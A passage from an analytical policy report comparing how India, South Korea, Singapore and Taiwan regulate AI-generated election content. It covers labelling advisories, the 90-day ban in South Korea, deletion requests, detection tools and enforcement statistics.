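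The January advisory already asked for labels on both. But a worker for the opposition Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD) said a one-minute AI video cost 2,000 to 3,000 rupees, about a third of what a filmed one used to cost, which meant there would be many of them. Parties also treated disclosure as optional, which was more or less true without the code in force.

The ECI did respond to one AI video that summer, posting a warning on X on 16 August about a Congress video that accused it of helping to steal votes. LatestLY's *Bihar Assembly Elections 2025* (2025) reproduced the post, which called the clip AI-generated and an attempt to mislead the people of Bihar. In effect the ECI applied its own label, though to a video that accused the ECI itself.

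Police did most of the enforcement during the campaign. According to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025), the Economic Offences Unit of Bihar Police had filed 21 first information reports, the documents that open a criminal investigation, by 29 October. Six concerned AI deepfakes. The unit identified 17 links to such videos, sent platforms notices to take them down, and recommended that the government block two. Platforms removed 184 posts and links of all kinds after police notices.

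The unit acted against posts from the BJP as well as from the two opposition parties, but the parties were accused of stirring up religious and caste hatred. The police described the deepfake cases as voter manipulation and did not mention missing labels. Seventeen links is also a small number for an election in which one party alone had a social media team of about 100. Either realistic fakes were rare or the police found only some of them.

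Nobody appears to have counted the labels in a proper sample of party accounts in Bihar. The closest attempt is Waghre's reading of selected BJP posts, few if any of which followed the guidelines. An audit would be fairly easy, because parties must keep records of their AI material and the ECI could compare these with what each party posted. As far as is publicly known, the ECI has not asked any party for its records.

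### The video of Modi's mother

In September 2025, a private petition led to a court order over a Congress video. The order had little to do with labelling, although the video has become a standard example of Indian action against political AI.

The Bihar unit of Congress posted the video of Modi with his late mother on X on 10 September, according to Madhyamam's *Cong ordered by Patna HC to remove AI-generated video of PM Modi*. BJP leaders called it insulting, and Congress defended it as a message against dragging families into politics, according to Patna Press' *AI Video of PM Modi's Late Mother Sparks Row* (2025). On 15 September an advocate petitioned the Patna High Court on the grounds that the video was defamatory and broke the limits on parties in the Representation of the People Act, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025).

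Two days later the court ordered that the video not be circulated until further notice. The judges relied on constitutional rights to dignity, reputation and equality, and held that on a first look the video humiliated "a sizeable class of persons", according to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* (2025). On that reasoning, a label would not have been a defence. The court asked the ECI, Meta, Google and X, among others, to respond. Congress had deleted the video after the backlash, Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (2025) reported.

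The court issued its order seven days after the post, which is quick for a court but still 56 times the three hours in the ECI's advisory. The drawback of this speed was that the judges restrained a piece of political satire before hearing full arguments. A party deciding whether to label its next satire would learn from this case that the label might not protect it.

### The Assam BJP video

On 15 September, five days after the Congress video, the BJP's Assam unit posted a 36-second AI video titled "Assam without BJP". It shows men in skullcaps and women in burqas taking over the airport, tea estates and historic monuments, and claims that the state would become 90 percent Muslim. SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities* pointed out that the figure was 34 percent in the 2011 census. The video tells viewers to choose their vote carefully. The state's information minister defended it as a warning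 about illegal immigration.

The video probably had no AI notice, since SabrangIndia's account of the on-screen text mentions none, but no report confirms this. A notice may not have helped much. Viewers could see that the video was about an imagined future, and the harm came from its portrayal of Muslims. An "AI-Generated" label wouldn't have corrected that portrayal or the false statistic.

By the afternoon of 18 September, the video had 4.6 million views and 6,100 reposts, according to the court application quoted in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues notice on plea seeking removal of BJP Assam video* (2025). Congress complained to the police that day and also wrote to the State Election Commission. The ECI had not responded when The Wire's *Ahead of 2026 Polls, Assam BJP Posts Islamophobic Video* (2025) appeared, although appeals to religion are a corrupt practice under the 1951 act.

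Jurisdiction may be part of the explanation. The next vote in Assam, on 22 September, was for the council of Bodoland, an autonomous area, according to Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video*. State commissions run local polls, and the ECI runs those for parliament and the state assemblies. The ECI's next election in Assam was months away, and its code of conduct was not in force there. A party can choose such a moment to release something inflammatory, whether or not the BJP did so on purpose.

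On 7 October, 22 days after the post, the Supreme Court asked X and the other respondents to reply to the application for removal and postponed the matter to 28 October. The Patna court had restrained the Congress video two days after the petition. The two cases are weak evidence that courts protect the prime minister faster than they protect Muslims in Assam, because they were before different courts and one was a fresh petition while the other was an application within a long-running hate-speech case. They do show that the result depended on which judges heard the case, and that no election official had to decide anything in either one.

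### The 2026 changes to the IT Rules

The government moved part of the labelling duty into binding law in February 2026. It published amendments to the Information Technology Rules on 10 February and brought them into force ten days later, in time for the assembly elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry that spring. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains the main duties, which fall on platforms:

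- A platform that offers tools for making synthetic media must label the results prominently and embed permanent metadata that identifies where they came from. It may not let users strip these markers out.
- A platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answers, and label whatever it confirms.
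- Any platform must obey a removal order from a court or the government within three hours. The limit had been 36 hours.

A large platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through fails its "due diligence" obligations and risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. This is a stronger threat than anything in the ECI's advisories, but it applies to platforms such as Meta and X. A party that lies in its declaration faces little more risk of action by the ECI than before.

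The rules and the advisory also cover different things. The rules apply to content that looks authentic, whoever uploads it. They exclude cartoons and edits such as colour correction and translation. The advisory covers all AI campaign material, including cartoons, but only from parties, candidates and their representatives. So only the rules cover a deepfake from an anonymous supporter, and only the advisory covers the Chacha Chaudhary clips. Both cover a party's deepfake of a rival.

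The government's October 2025 draft rules included the same 10 percent minimum for labels as the ECI's advisory, which followed two days later. The final rules, which have legal force, require only that a label be prominent. The 10 percent minimum therefore remains only in the advisory, which nobody can be fined for ignoring.

### Enforcement in the 2026 assembly elections

Between 15 March 2026, when the ECI announced the elections, and 19 April, officials acted on more than 11,000 social media posts, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026). The total includes posts that broke the code, threatened public order or spread false stories about the voting process, with or without AI. "Acted on" covers removals, police cases, and clarifications and rebuttals, which leave the post online. The ECI restated the labelling duty in the same press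 note but did not say how many of the posts used AI or lacked a label.

AI videos were an ordinary campaign tool in Kerala, which voted on 9 April. Kerala Kaumudi's *AI videos and reels dominate election campaigns* described parties competing through short reels made for phones. The BJP, Congress and the Left all used synthetic videos, including fabricated processions, according to the OECD AI incident tracker's automated summary of news reports, *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections*.

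The Kerala case that drew police action involved an X account that did not belong to a party. In late March police registered a case against its operator over an AI video of the prime minister and the ECI that they called misleading and defamatory. They also sent X a legal notice to remove it, as Onmanorama's *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI* (2026) reported. The police said the video could mislead the public and damage trust in constitutional bodies. They did not say whether it was labelled or when it was posted, so how quickly they acted cannot be determined. X had not responded when The Wire published *Kerala Police File FIR Against X User Over AI Video*.

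Kerala Police, then under the ECI's control because the code was in force, also sent removal notices over accurate posts. The ECI had circulated an outdated 2019 document that carried a BJP seal by mistake, and people posted about it. South First's *BJP seal on ECI document* reports that a police notice dated 24 March called one such post an affront to a national institution and demanded its removal under the Information Technology Act. This is a good reason to be wary of giving the ECI stronger powers over AI content. In Kerala, the existing powers over online posts were used within days against both a critic's fake and an accurate report of the ECI's own mistake, while unlabelled party videos drew no comparable public action.

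In one of two outside audits of labelling that spring, The Quint's fact-checking team (2026) found at least 19 widely shared AI election videos from Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu between January and April, often without adequate disclosure. The sample can't give a compliance rate because the videos were picked for how widely they spread, but it shows that popular clips still lacked adequate labels after the ECI had fixed the size of the label.

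The second audit is larger and covers only Assam. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, an advocacy group based in the Netherlands, examined over 2,400 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026 and judged 432 of them likely to be AI-made. BOOM's *The Reel Election* (2026) reported that most of the 432 had no AI disclosure, but the specific counts are lower, with 64 unlabelled posts on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, a total of 172, or 40 percent. If the other 260 all had labels, compliance would be 60 percent, whereas "most" suggests it was below 50 percent. Without the group's post-by-post data, the true rate could be anywhere up to 60 percent.

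The finding on enforcement is clearer. The group counted 119 alleged violations, 15 of them linked to the personal account of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, and found no public removal, warning or penalty for any of them. Thirty-one deepfake videos of the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi stayed online without a warning, and the Assam BJP account that had posted the September video helped spread them. One AI video, which showed Sarma shooting at two Muslim men, did disappear, but the account that posted it probably deleted it. The group is a campaigning organisation and decided for itself what counted as a violation, so 119 may be too high. If the ECI did act, it could easily show this by publishing a list of the posts it acted on in Assam.

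### Does an advisory level the field?

The ECI justified the October advisory as much by fairness between parties as by honesty towards voters. It wrote that realistic fakes were "contaminating the level-playing field in the electoral arena" (quoted in LatestLY's *ECI Issues Advisory To Control Misuse of AI-Generated Content During Elections*, 2025). This reasoning makes sense because a label takes up a tenth of the screen and makes a video less persuasive, so no party wants to be the only one using it. A common rule places the same burden on every party.

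But this argument only works if each party expects the others to comply. Suppose a realistic AI video wins a party 100 votes without a label and 60 with one. If two rivals both label, neither gains an advantage. If only one does, it falls 40 votes behind. Each party is 40 votes better off leaving the label out, whatever its rival does, and under the advisory it loses little by doing so. A labelling rule that parties can safely ignore favours those that ignore it, which is the reverse of what the ECI wanted.

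An advisory does have advantages. The ECI could issue one 13 days before a vote and have it apply at once, when a statute would have taken months. Rivals and journalists can check the 10 percent standard by measuring the label. After the Kerala notices, it is also reassuring that nobody can go to prison for leaving a label off a cartoon. As a middle course, the ECI could publish the name of every party that omits a label, along with the post, within a day. This would need no new law, and it would give parties a reason to expect their rivals to face some consequence for breaking the rule.

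The advisory did not cover pages that support a party without belonging to it. In Assam, one Instagram account of unclear ownership, Politooons, drew 40.2 million views, 88 percent of the views of all the AI posts in the audit. The advisory did not apply to it unless somebody could show that the party or its representatives ran the account. Even if every other account had labelled every post, the labels would have covered at most 12 percent of the views.

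## Labelling and a 90-day ban in South Korea

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act applies to everyone, and courts can punish a breach with prison. India's advisories, by contrast, did not cover unofficial pages such as Politooons, and no court could fine a party for ignoring them. But the South Korean law bans realistic AI campaign material altogether in the 90 days before an election, when most campaigning happens, so its labelling rule applies to very little of that material.

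### What Article 82-8 bans and what it allows

From 90 days before an election until polling day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if the material is hard to distinguish from reality. At other times, people may campaign with such material if they clearly mark it as virtual in the way the National Election Commission (NEC) prescribes.

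The NEC's casebook for the June 2026 local elections explains how officials interpret these words. Retouching a photo by hand in Photoshop does not count as AI, but using the program's AI features does. Text is exempt, even if a chatbot wrote it. Officials judge realism by an ordinary viewer's impression, so a clip can fall under the ban even if someone who studied it closely or knew a lot about deepfakes would have spotted the fake. Even a cartoon character can be banned if it speaks in a candidate's voice and the whole scene could pass for a real one.

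The casebook also tells people to delete older deepfakes before the 90 days begin. The ban for the 3 June 2026 vote began on 5 March, so a supporter who lawfully posted a labelled deepfake on 4 March would have broken the law by leaving it online the next day.

Some political uses of deepfakes remain lawful during the 90 days, including legislators' reports on their own work, ordinary party activity and appeals to vote, as long as they don't amount to campaigning. The NEC treats a deepfake as campaigning if someone other than the legislator makes it to publicise the legislator's record.

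| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Campaigning with a realistic fake in the last 90 days, labelled or not | 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |
| Omitting the label at other times | Administrative fine of 10 million won |
| Omitting the label on a falsehood meant to help a candidate | 5 years, or a fine of 50 million won |
| Omitting the label on a falsehood meant to defeat a candidate | 7 years, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |
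| Ignoring an election commission's deletion request once | Administrative fine of 3 million won |
| Ignoring two or more requests | 2 years, or a fine of 4 million won |

Someone who spreads a falsehood about a candidate in a labelled deepfake outside the 90 days still commits the ordinary offence of publishing false facts. Leaving out the label raises the maximum fine from 30 to 50 million won but does not change the maximum prison terms of five and seven years. If party officials or a company's employees break the ban in the course of their work, the organisation must also pay a fine unless it took reasonable care to prevent the breach.

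### How lawmakers moved from labels to a ban

South Korea initially relied on labelling. Before the 2022 elections, the NEC allowed campaigns to use deepfakes if they disclosed them and avoided falsehood and slander, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. The People Power Party (PPP) took advantage of this with "AI Yoon", an avatar of its presidential candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, that gave cheeky answers to the public's questions and was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties.

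That June, after Yoon had won, some PPP candidates in the local elections used an avatar of the new president in videos that appeared to show him endorsing them. The NEC could do little because the election law had no penalty for this, according to Daum.

When a National Assembly committee took up the question in November 2023, its members at first favoured allowing AI material broadly and requiring a label. Some pointed out that AI could make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a PPP member of the committee, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the scope for abuse was wide. On 24 November the parties failed to agree, and there was talk of dropping the bill.

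On 4 December, the negotiators compromised on labels in normal times and a 90-day ban before elections. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reported that they had looked at California, which restricted deepfakes for 60 days before a vote, and Texas, which restricted them for 30. They took the 90-day period from an existing Korean rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their work shortly before an election. Kim Young-bae, who led the talks for the Democratic Party, said the ban would apply even to candidates who made deepfakes of themselves.

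Jang's argument was a strange reason to prefer a ban, since a ban also needs a definition. The phrase "difficult to distinguish from reality" left that definition to the NEC.

The full Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December. It took effect a month after its promulgation, so the ban and the labelling duty both began on 29 January 2024. Until then, people could campaign with unlabelled fakes unless another law stopped them. The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* had given the start of the ban as 11 January, exactly 90 days before the April election.

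### Why labels had no role in the 2025 election

The entire 2025 snap presidential race fell within the 90-day ban period. Counting back from the 3 June vote gives a start date of 5 March, a month before the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April.

The ban may have started before anyone knew there would be an election. Under other articles of the Act, such as those on banners and printed material, restrictions for by-elections and similar votes begin once the reason for the election is settled. Article 82-8 has no such wording. Read literally, it made campaign deepfakes illegal from 5 March, including a 26 March clip that showed Lee Jae-myung, who later became the Democratic candidate, locked in a police cell. A more lenient reading would start the ban on 4 April, when the reason for the election was settled.

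In theory, the labelling duty applied until the ban began. Parliament had impeached Yoon in December 2024, so supporters of likely successors had a reason to start promoting them early. But the casebook cites a Supreme Court ruling that campaigning means promoting someone's victory or defeat in a particular election. The next presidential election was not due until 2027, so a labelled clip from the winter of 2024–25 might not have counted as campaigning.

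The local elections of June 2026 were therefore the first national vote with a real labelling period. Campaigners could use labelled deepfakes from the summer of 2025 until 4 March 2026. Nobody appears to have counted how many did, or how many left the label off.

### How the NEC finds and judges a fake

For the 2025 election, the NEC set up a special team against false information and slander, which began full monitoring on 9 April. Including the regional commissions' cyber teams, about 500 people looked for deepfakes, mainly on large online communities, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election*. In December 2025, six months before the 2026 vote, the NEC formed a team of 440.

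A suspicious post goes through up to three checks. Staff first look and listen, then run a detection program, and finally ask AI experts. The NEC described these checks in a notice of 23 April 2025, which 김 reported in *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*.

In 2026 the NEC's staff used Aegis, a program that the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute developed together. An NEC official said the staff increasingly depended on it because they could not tell many fake videos from real footage by eye. The forensic service had also built a detector with the interior ministry and shared it with the NEC during the 2025 campaign. According to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025), the developers of that detector used about 2.3 million video and audio samples, and it helped the NEC find and remove more than 10,000 posts. It is unclear whether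 Aegis is a version of the same model.

The ministry puts its detector's accuracy at about 92 percent, as Ahn (2026) reported in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*. That is good, but not good enough for the detector to be used alone. Suppose it scanned 1,000 clips, of which 100 were fakes, and was right 92 percent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag 72 of the 900 real clips, so 44 percent of the clips it flagged would be real. If staff had already picked out suspicious clips by eye, so that 900 of the 1,000 were fakes, it would catch 828 and wrongly flag only 8. The first check by eye therefore matters a great deal, but it gets harder as fakes improve.

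Detection shows only that AI made a clip. For the clip to be illegal, officials must also decide that it could pass for real and that its purpose is campaigning. *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that the NEC told Korean platforms at a meeting in April 2025 that a clip was illegal if there was even a slight chance viewers would take it for real. The notice of 23 April gave simple examples of illegal campaigning, such as making an AI image or voice clip of a favourite candidate and posting it with words of support.

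### Deletion requests and the time they take

The NEC can't delete material itself, but it can ask the person who posted it or the platform to do so, and the law requires them to comply without delay. This makes a Korean deletion request closer to an order than a Philippine one, which relied on Meta's goodwill. A platform that disagrees has three days to object. A platform that removes a post must tell its author that the request came from an election commission, and the author then also has three days to object. Candidates can send requests too, and can turn to the commission if a platform ignores them.

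In practice, foreign platforms were slow to remove illegal election posts. Jung Heeyong, a PPP legislator, obtained NEC data on 251,379 such posts from the two elections of 2022 and those of 2024 and 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*, removal took an average of 3.5 days on domestic platforms and 13.6 days on foreign ones. In all, 11,105 posts were still online, a few of them after almost four years. About a tenth of the reported posts on Facebook, Instagram and X remained online.

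These averages cover all illegal election posts. About 70 percent of the posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls, and only 10,898, about 4 percent, were deepfakes. Platforms may have handled a fake video of a presidential candidate much faster than an old poll. A few posts that stayed up for years could also have raised the averages, so the typical wait was probably shorter.

Even so, the average removal time of 13.6 days is longer than the official campaign for the 2026 local elections, which lasted 13 days, from 21 May to 2 June. If the NEC had reported a post to a foreign platform on the first morning, an average removal would have taken until polling day. The penalties for ignoring requests are unlikely to worry a company the size of Meta, since the fine for a first refusal is at most 3 million won, or about €2,000.

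### Deletion requests and sanctions at three elections

| Election | Deletion requests for deepfakes | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 384 by 9 April; about 388 in the final count | 1 warning and 2 compliance requests by 9 April |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | 1 complaint, against 3 people |
| Local, June 2026 | 8,832 by 20 May; 10,319 by 27 May | 2 complaints, 1 request for an investigation and 32 warnings by 20 May; 51 people in 32 police cases by polling day |

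Reports give the 2024 figure as 384, 387 or 388. On the eve of that vote, the NEC had made 384 deletion requests, issued one warning and sent two compliance requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*. These add up to 387, and the figure of 388 probably includes one later action. The NEC also requested the deletion of 72,964 other posts that spring, so deepfakes were a tiny part of its online work.

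The table's last count for 2026, from a week before the vote, comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The NEC had added 1,487 requests in the previous seven days. At that pace, the 2026 total would have reached about 11,800, somewhat above the total for 2025.

Requests rose 27-fold within 14 months, from 388 to 10,510. Their number depends on how many fakes people post, what share of them officials find, and what share of those they judge illegal, so the number of fakes need not have risen 27-fold. For example, a fivefold rise in fakes would produce the same increase in requests if the share found tripled and the share judged illegal rose by a factor of 1.8.

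There were almost certainly more fakes in 2025. Free image generators had become popular that spring, and the NEC cited a craze for profile pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli as a sign of how easily anyone could now make such images. A presidential race also gives people more reason to mock the candidates. But officials were also searching harder, with a new special team and a new detector, and the ministry credits the detector with helping to find most of the total.

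The 2026 figures suggest that the tools alone don't explain the rise. The count was about the same as in 2025, even though image and video generators had another year to improve and the monitoring teams were of similar size. However, the 2026 contests were thousands of local races, which rarely attract as much attention as two presidential candidates.

The NEC could settle much of this by running its current detector on an archive of posts from early 2024. If it found thousands of fakes the monitors had missed, better searching would explain most of the rise.

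### Three cases that were each called the first

Few of these posts led to punishment. News reports have called three different cases the first enforcement of the deepfake rules, and each was the first of its kind.

On 29 May 2025 the NEC filed a criminal complaint against three YouTube channel operators. They had allegedly posted 35 times in online communities with images of the two main candidates, Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo, in prison uniforms. They had also allegedly posted ten videos in which AI-made newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. This was the first complaint under the 90-day ban, which had taken effect 16 months earlier. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) collects Korean headlines that called it the first since the law was made.

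On 22 December 2025 the NEC announced that its branch in a small city in North Gyeongsang province had fined two people 5 million won each, half the maximum, for leaving out the label. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described this as the first enforcement case under the law. More precisely, it was the first known penalty for breaching the labelling duty, and apparently the first that anyone had to pay under the deepfake rules. A complaint is only a request for the police or prosecutors to investigate.

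The third case came on 9 February 2026. Park Seong-jin, a Democrat running for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan, had posted a fake news report saying that TIME magazine had chosen Park as the person to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The NEC filed a complaint over false information, and Park withdrew two weeks later. Daum called it the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions took effect, but there had been a complaint in May 2025. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* more accurately describes Park as the first election candidate whom the authorities reported. The ban had not yet started, so the case must rest on the rules about falsehoods and labels. It was probably also the first complaint under the heavier penalties for an unlabelled falsehood.

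Police became much more active during the 2026 campaign. They had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases by polling day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen cases involved video, fifteen images and one a voice. The 51 people were about 1 percent of the 4,191 caught for election offences of all kinds, most of whom were still under investigation at the time. The deadline for bringing charges was 3 December 2026.

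Some suspects may be close to campaigns. In the race for governor of South Gyeongsang, police investigated allegations that one candidate's team had made and spread deepfake videos to defame an opponent, and suspected public officials of involvement, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation in South Korea's Gyeongnam Governor* (2026).

For most people who broke the ban in 2026, the worst consequence was losing the post. Police probably caught between one in 200 and one in 13 of the people who posted fakes. The lower figure assumes that each of the 10,319 posts had a different author. The higher figure assumes that everyone posted as much as the three YouTubers from 2025, who had 45 posts between them, or 15 each. In that case, about 690 people would have made the posts. The average was probably below 15, since the NEC is likely to have chosen unusually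 prolific people for its first complaint.

### The case for the ban and the complaints of supporters

The best argument for the ban is that officials can enforce it quickly. If a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe appeared three days before a vote, officials would need time to prove that the bribe never happened. Under Article 82-8 they need to show only that AI made the video, that it looks real and that it serves a campaign. In February 2026 Koo Ja-hyun, then acting prosecutor general, argued that people could hardly tell such fakes from real footage and that the harm could be impossible to undo, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*.

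The ban also covers many harmless posts. In May 2026 an AI-made image spread online that seemed to show Cho Kuk, a party leader running in a parliamentary by-election, from behind as he carried shopping bags through a market. Thousands of people saw it, and Cho's campaign said it was not involved. The image gave a false impression that Cho had gone shopping, but did no other obvious harm. The NEC says people often ask why it interferes with posts they made simply as fans.

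Open Net Korea, a group that campaigns for free expression online, made this objection in legal terms in its constitutional complaint of October 2025. It argues that the ban does not distinguish between true and false content, or between facts and opinions. The ban covers satire, reconstructions of events that other evidence has proved, and campaign videos in which AI has only improved the weather. It also stops people who fear retaliation from campaigning behind a realistic virtual persona. The group cites Constitutional Court rulings that political speech must be restricted as little as possible, with freedom as the rule and prohibition as the exception.

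Open Net also argues that the ban is unnecessary because South Korea already punished false statements about candidates. This is partly right. Publishing a falsehood to defeat a candidate carries up to seven years in prison, the same as breaking the ban, and Park's fake TIME report shows that the authorities could act against a deceptive clip without the ban. But the older offence requires a false statement of fact, which takes longer to establish and can be disputed when the content is an image. The pictures of candidates in prison uniforms, for example, could be read as a claim that they were in jail or as a joke about their legal troubles.

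The ban covers only AI, so it does not apply to someone who pastes a candidate's head onto a prisoner's body by hand. A person convicted of making the same picture with an image generator faces a fine of at least 10 million won.

A narrower ban could keep most of the benefit. Lawmakers could limit it to realistic fakes that show a real person saying or doing something that never happened, and exempt material that person has agreed to. Officials could still act quickly against the bribery video, while improved weather and a candidate's own avatar would be legal. The image of Cho Kuk would remain illegal unless Cho consented, so some fans would still lose their posts.

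The NEC could also reduce the harm by filing complaints only about deceptive material, and the small number of sanctions suggests that it has mostly done so. But supporters have to rely on its restraint, because the statute sets the same minimum fine for a flattering picture as for a forged confession. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects court rulings over several elections to produce clearer standards. Until then, the safest choice for supporters in the last 90 days before an election is to post no realistic AI material, even with a label.

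## Removal on a candidate's complaint in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's law is close to the narrower ban that would have spared most South Korean fans. It applies only to realistic fakes of candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. Taiwan's election laws cover the same kind of fake, and in both places the candidate can start the removal. Neither place has a provision on labels in these laws, so labeling a deceptive fake does not make it lawful. In the formula from the opening section, l is therefore zero and the protected share shrinks to c × f × r, so voters are protected only if fakes are found and removed in time.

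### What Singapore's law covers

Singapore's parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act on 15 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024)* (2024). It took effect on 22 January 2025, three months before the general election, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force* (2025). The bill in the records of the Parliament of Singapore makes it an offence to publish online election advertising that meets all of these conditions:

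- It contains audio, images or video of a candidate saying or doing something.
- The candidate did not in fact say or do it.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.
- Somebody made or altered it at least partly by digital means.

Very small edits can meet these conditions. In one of the bill's examples, an editor inserts a long pause between two sentences that a candidate spoke. In another, an edit makes a candidate's harmless remark at a kindergarten appear to have been made outside a casino.

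The bill has no exemption for consent. A candidate who doesn't speak Tamil and uses AI to deliver a Tamil speech, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements, seems to meet every condition, though a prosecutor would have little reason to bring the case. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information defines "advertising" broadly, as any online material that people can reasonably regard as helping or harming a party's or candidate's chances, so an unpaid post by an ordinary citizen counts.

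The ban runs from the writ, the formal order for an election, to the close of polls. In 2025 it lasted 19 days, from 15 April to 3 May, compared with 90 in South Korea. Until nominations closed on 23 April, it protected only people who had paid the election deposit and agreed to appear on a public list. If a party kept a newcomer's name secret until nomination day, that person was unprotected for the first eight days.

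The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order a social media service, an internet provider or the person who posted a fake to take it down or block it for users in Singapore. A candidate can ask for such an order, called a corrective direction, and declare that the content is false. A candidate who knowingly lies in the request commits an "illegal practice", which can lead to a fine or, for a winner, the loss of the seat.

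Publishing a banned fake carries a fine of up to S$1,000 (about €670), up to 12 months in prison, or both. A person who ignores a direction faces the same penalties, but a social media service can be fined up to S$1 million, more than 300 times the South Korean fine for a platform's first refusal. Someone who reposts a fake in good faith has a defence, but must prove there was no reason to doubt it.

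### The May 2025 election in Singapore

After the election, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes. She said most AI-made content was light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025). She gave no figures.

There appears to be no public record of a corrective direction against a deepfake of a candidate. The blocking order that became known covered Facebook posts by Malaysian politicians, which the media regulator IMDA blocked before the vote, according to another Marketing-Interactive headline. *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (Chelvan and Chan, 2025) explained that foreigners may not publish any election advertising in Singapore during an election, so officials didn't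 need to show that anything in those posts was fake. The 2024 amendment extended corrective directions to foreigners' advertising, which may have helped with such posts, but that change has nothing to do with AI.

The law may have deterred people. A year in prison is a severe penalty for a joke about a candidate, and a possible fine of S$1 million gives a platform reason to act quickly. But a short campaign would produce few deepfakes even without a law. If makers released one fake a day, there would be nine during Singapore's nine-day campaign and about 90 during the Philippines' three-month campaign. Teo argued that the compressed campaign amplified the risks. Both points can be true, because a short campaign leaves less time to make fakes and less time to correct them.

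Shortly after nomination day, when the ban was fully in force, more than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram posted misleading claims about parties and candidates. Many used AI-made pictures to pass as Singaporeans. The new law did not cover these pictures because they showed invented citizens rather than candidates. The law may have pushed the operators towards fake supporters, or they may never have wanted to fake a candidate, since fake locals are easy to create and useful. Either way, the law did not stop people from using AI to deceive voters.

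Teo partly credited social media users who flagged suspicious posts, and quick official clarifications. Singapore's news media are also unusually trusted. In a survey Teo cited, 75 percent of Singaporeans trusted The Straits Times, while the global average for news was 40 percent. Only one election has been held under the law and there is no count of deepfakes, so nobody can separate these causes. It would help to count the deepfakes of politicians that were online in the weeks before the writ, when the ban did not apply. If many disappeared on 15 April, when the ban began, the law probably deterred their makers.

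### Taiwan's police test

Taiwan's president promulgated changes to two election laws on 9 June 2023, as the minutes of Chiayi County's election commission, 嘉義縣選舉委員會 (2023), confirm. One law governs presidential elections. The other, the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, governs votes for the legislature and local offices, and recall votes, in which people decide whether to remove a politician early. An earlier draft would have let police ask platforms directly to take deepfakes down, Liberty Times Net reported. Under the final text the candidate has to make the request, and only after a police test:

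1. The candidate files a form and pays the police a fee to examine the recording.
2. Police decide whether it is a deepfake, which the act defines as a technical fabrication of a person's words or actions that could make others believe it.
3. If it is, the candidate sends the police findings and a written request to the platform or broadcaster, with a copy to the election commission.
4. A platform has two days from receiving the request to remove the recording or restrict access to it. A broadcaster has to stop airing it within the same time.

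A platform that misses the deadline faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly €5,500 to €270,000), and officials can fine it again if it still does nothing. For six months, the platform must also keep the recording and the details of whoever paid to run it, which prosecutors can use after the vote.

The prison terms apply separately from this procedure. The act for local elections has the same maximums as the presidential one, including seven years for using a deepfake of a candidate. If the person does it for money, the maximum rises to ten and a half years, and a court can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. As in Singapore, a label matters only as evidence that nobody was likely to believe the fake.

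Only the person shown can use the removal procedure, and that person must be a candidate, a prospective candidate or a party to a recall. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that President Lai Ching-te and former president Tsai Ing-wen were among the main targets of a China-linked network's fake videos, but neither could have used the procedure in the local elections of November 2026.

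### How often Taiwanese candidates used the procedure

No public count of requests for police tests appears to exist for any of the three sets of votes since 2023, so the procedure's use has to be inferred from cases and police totals.

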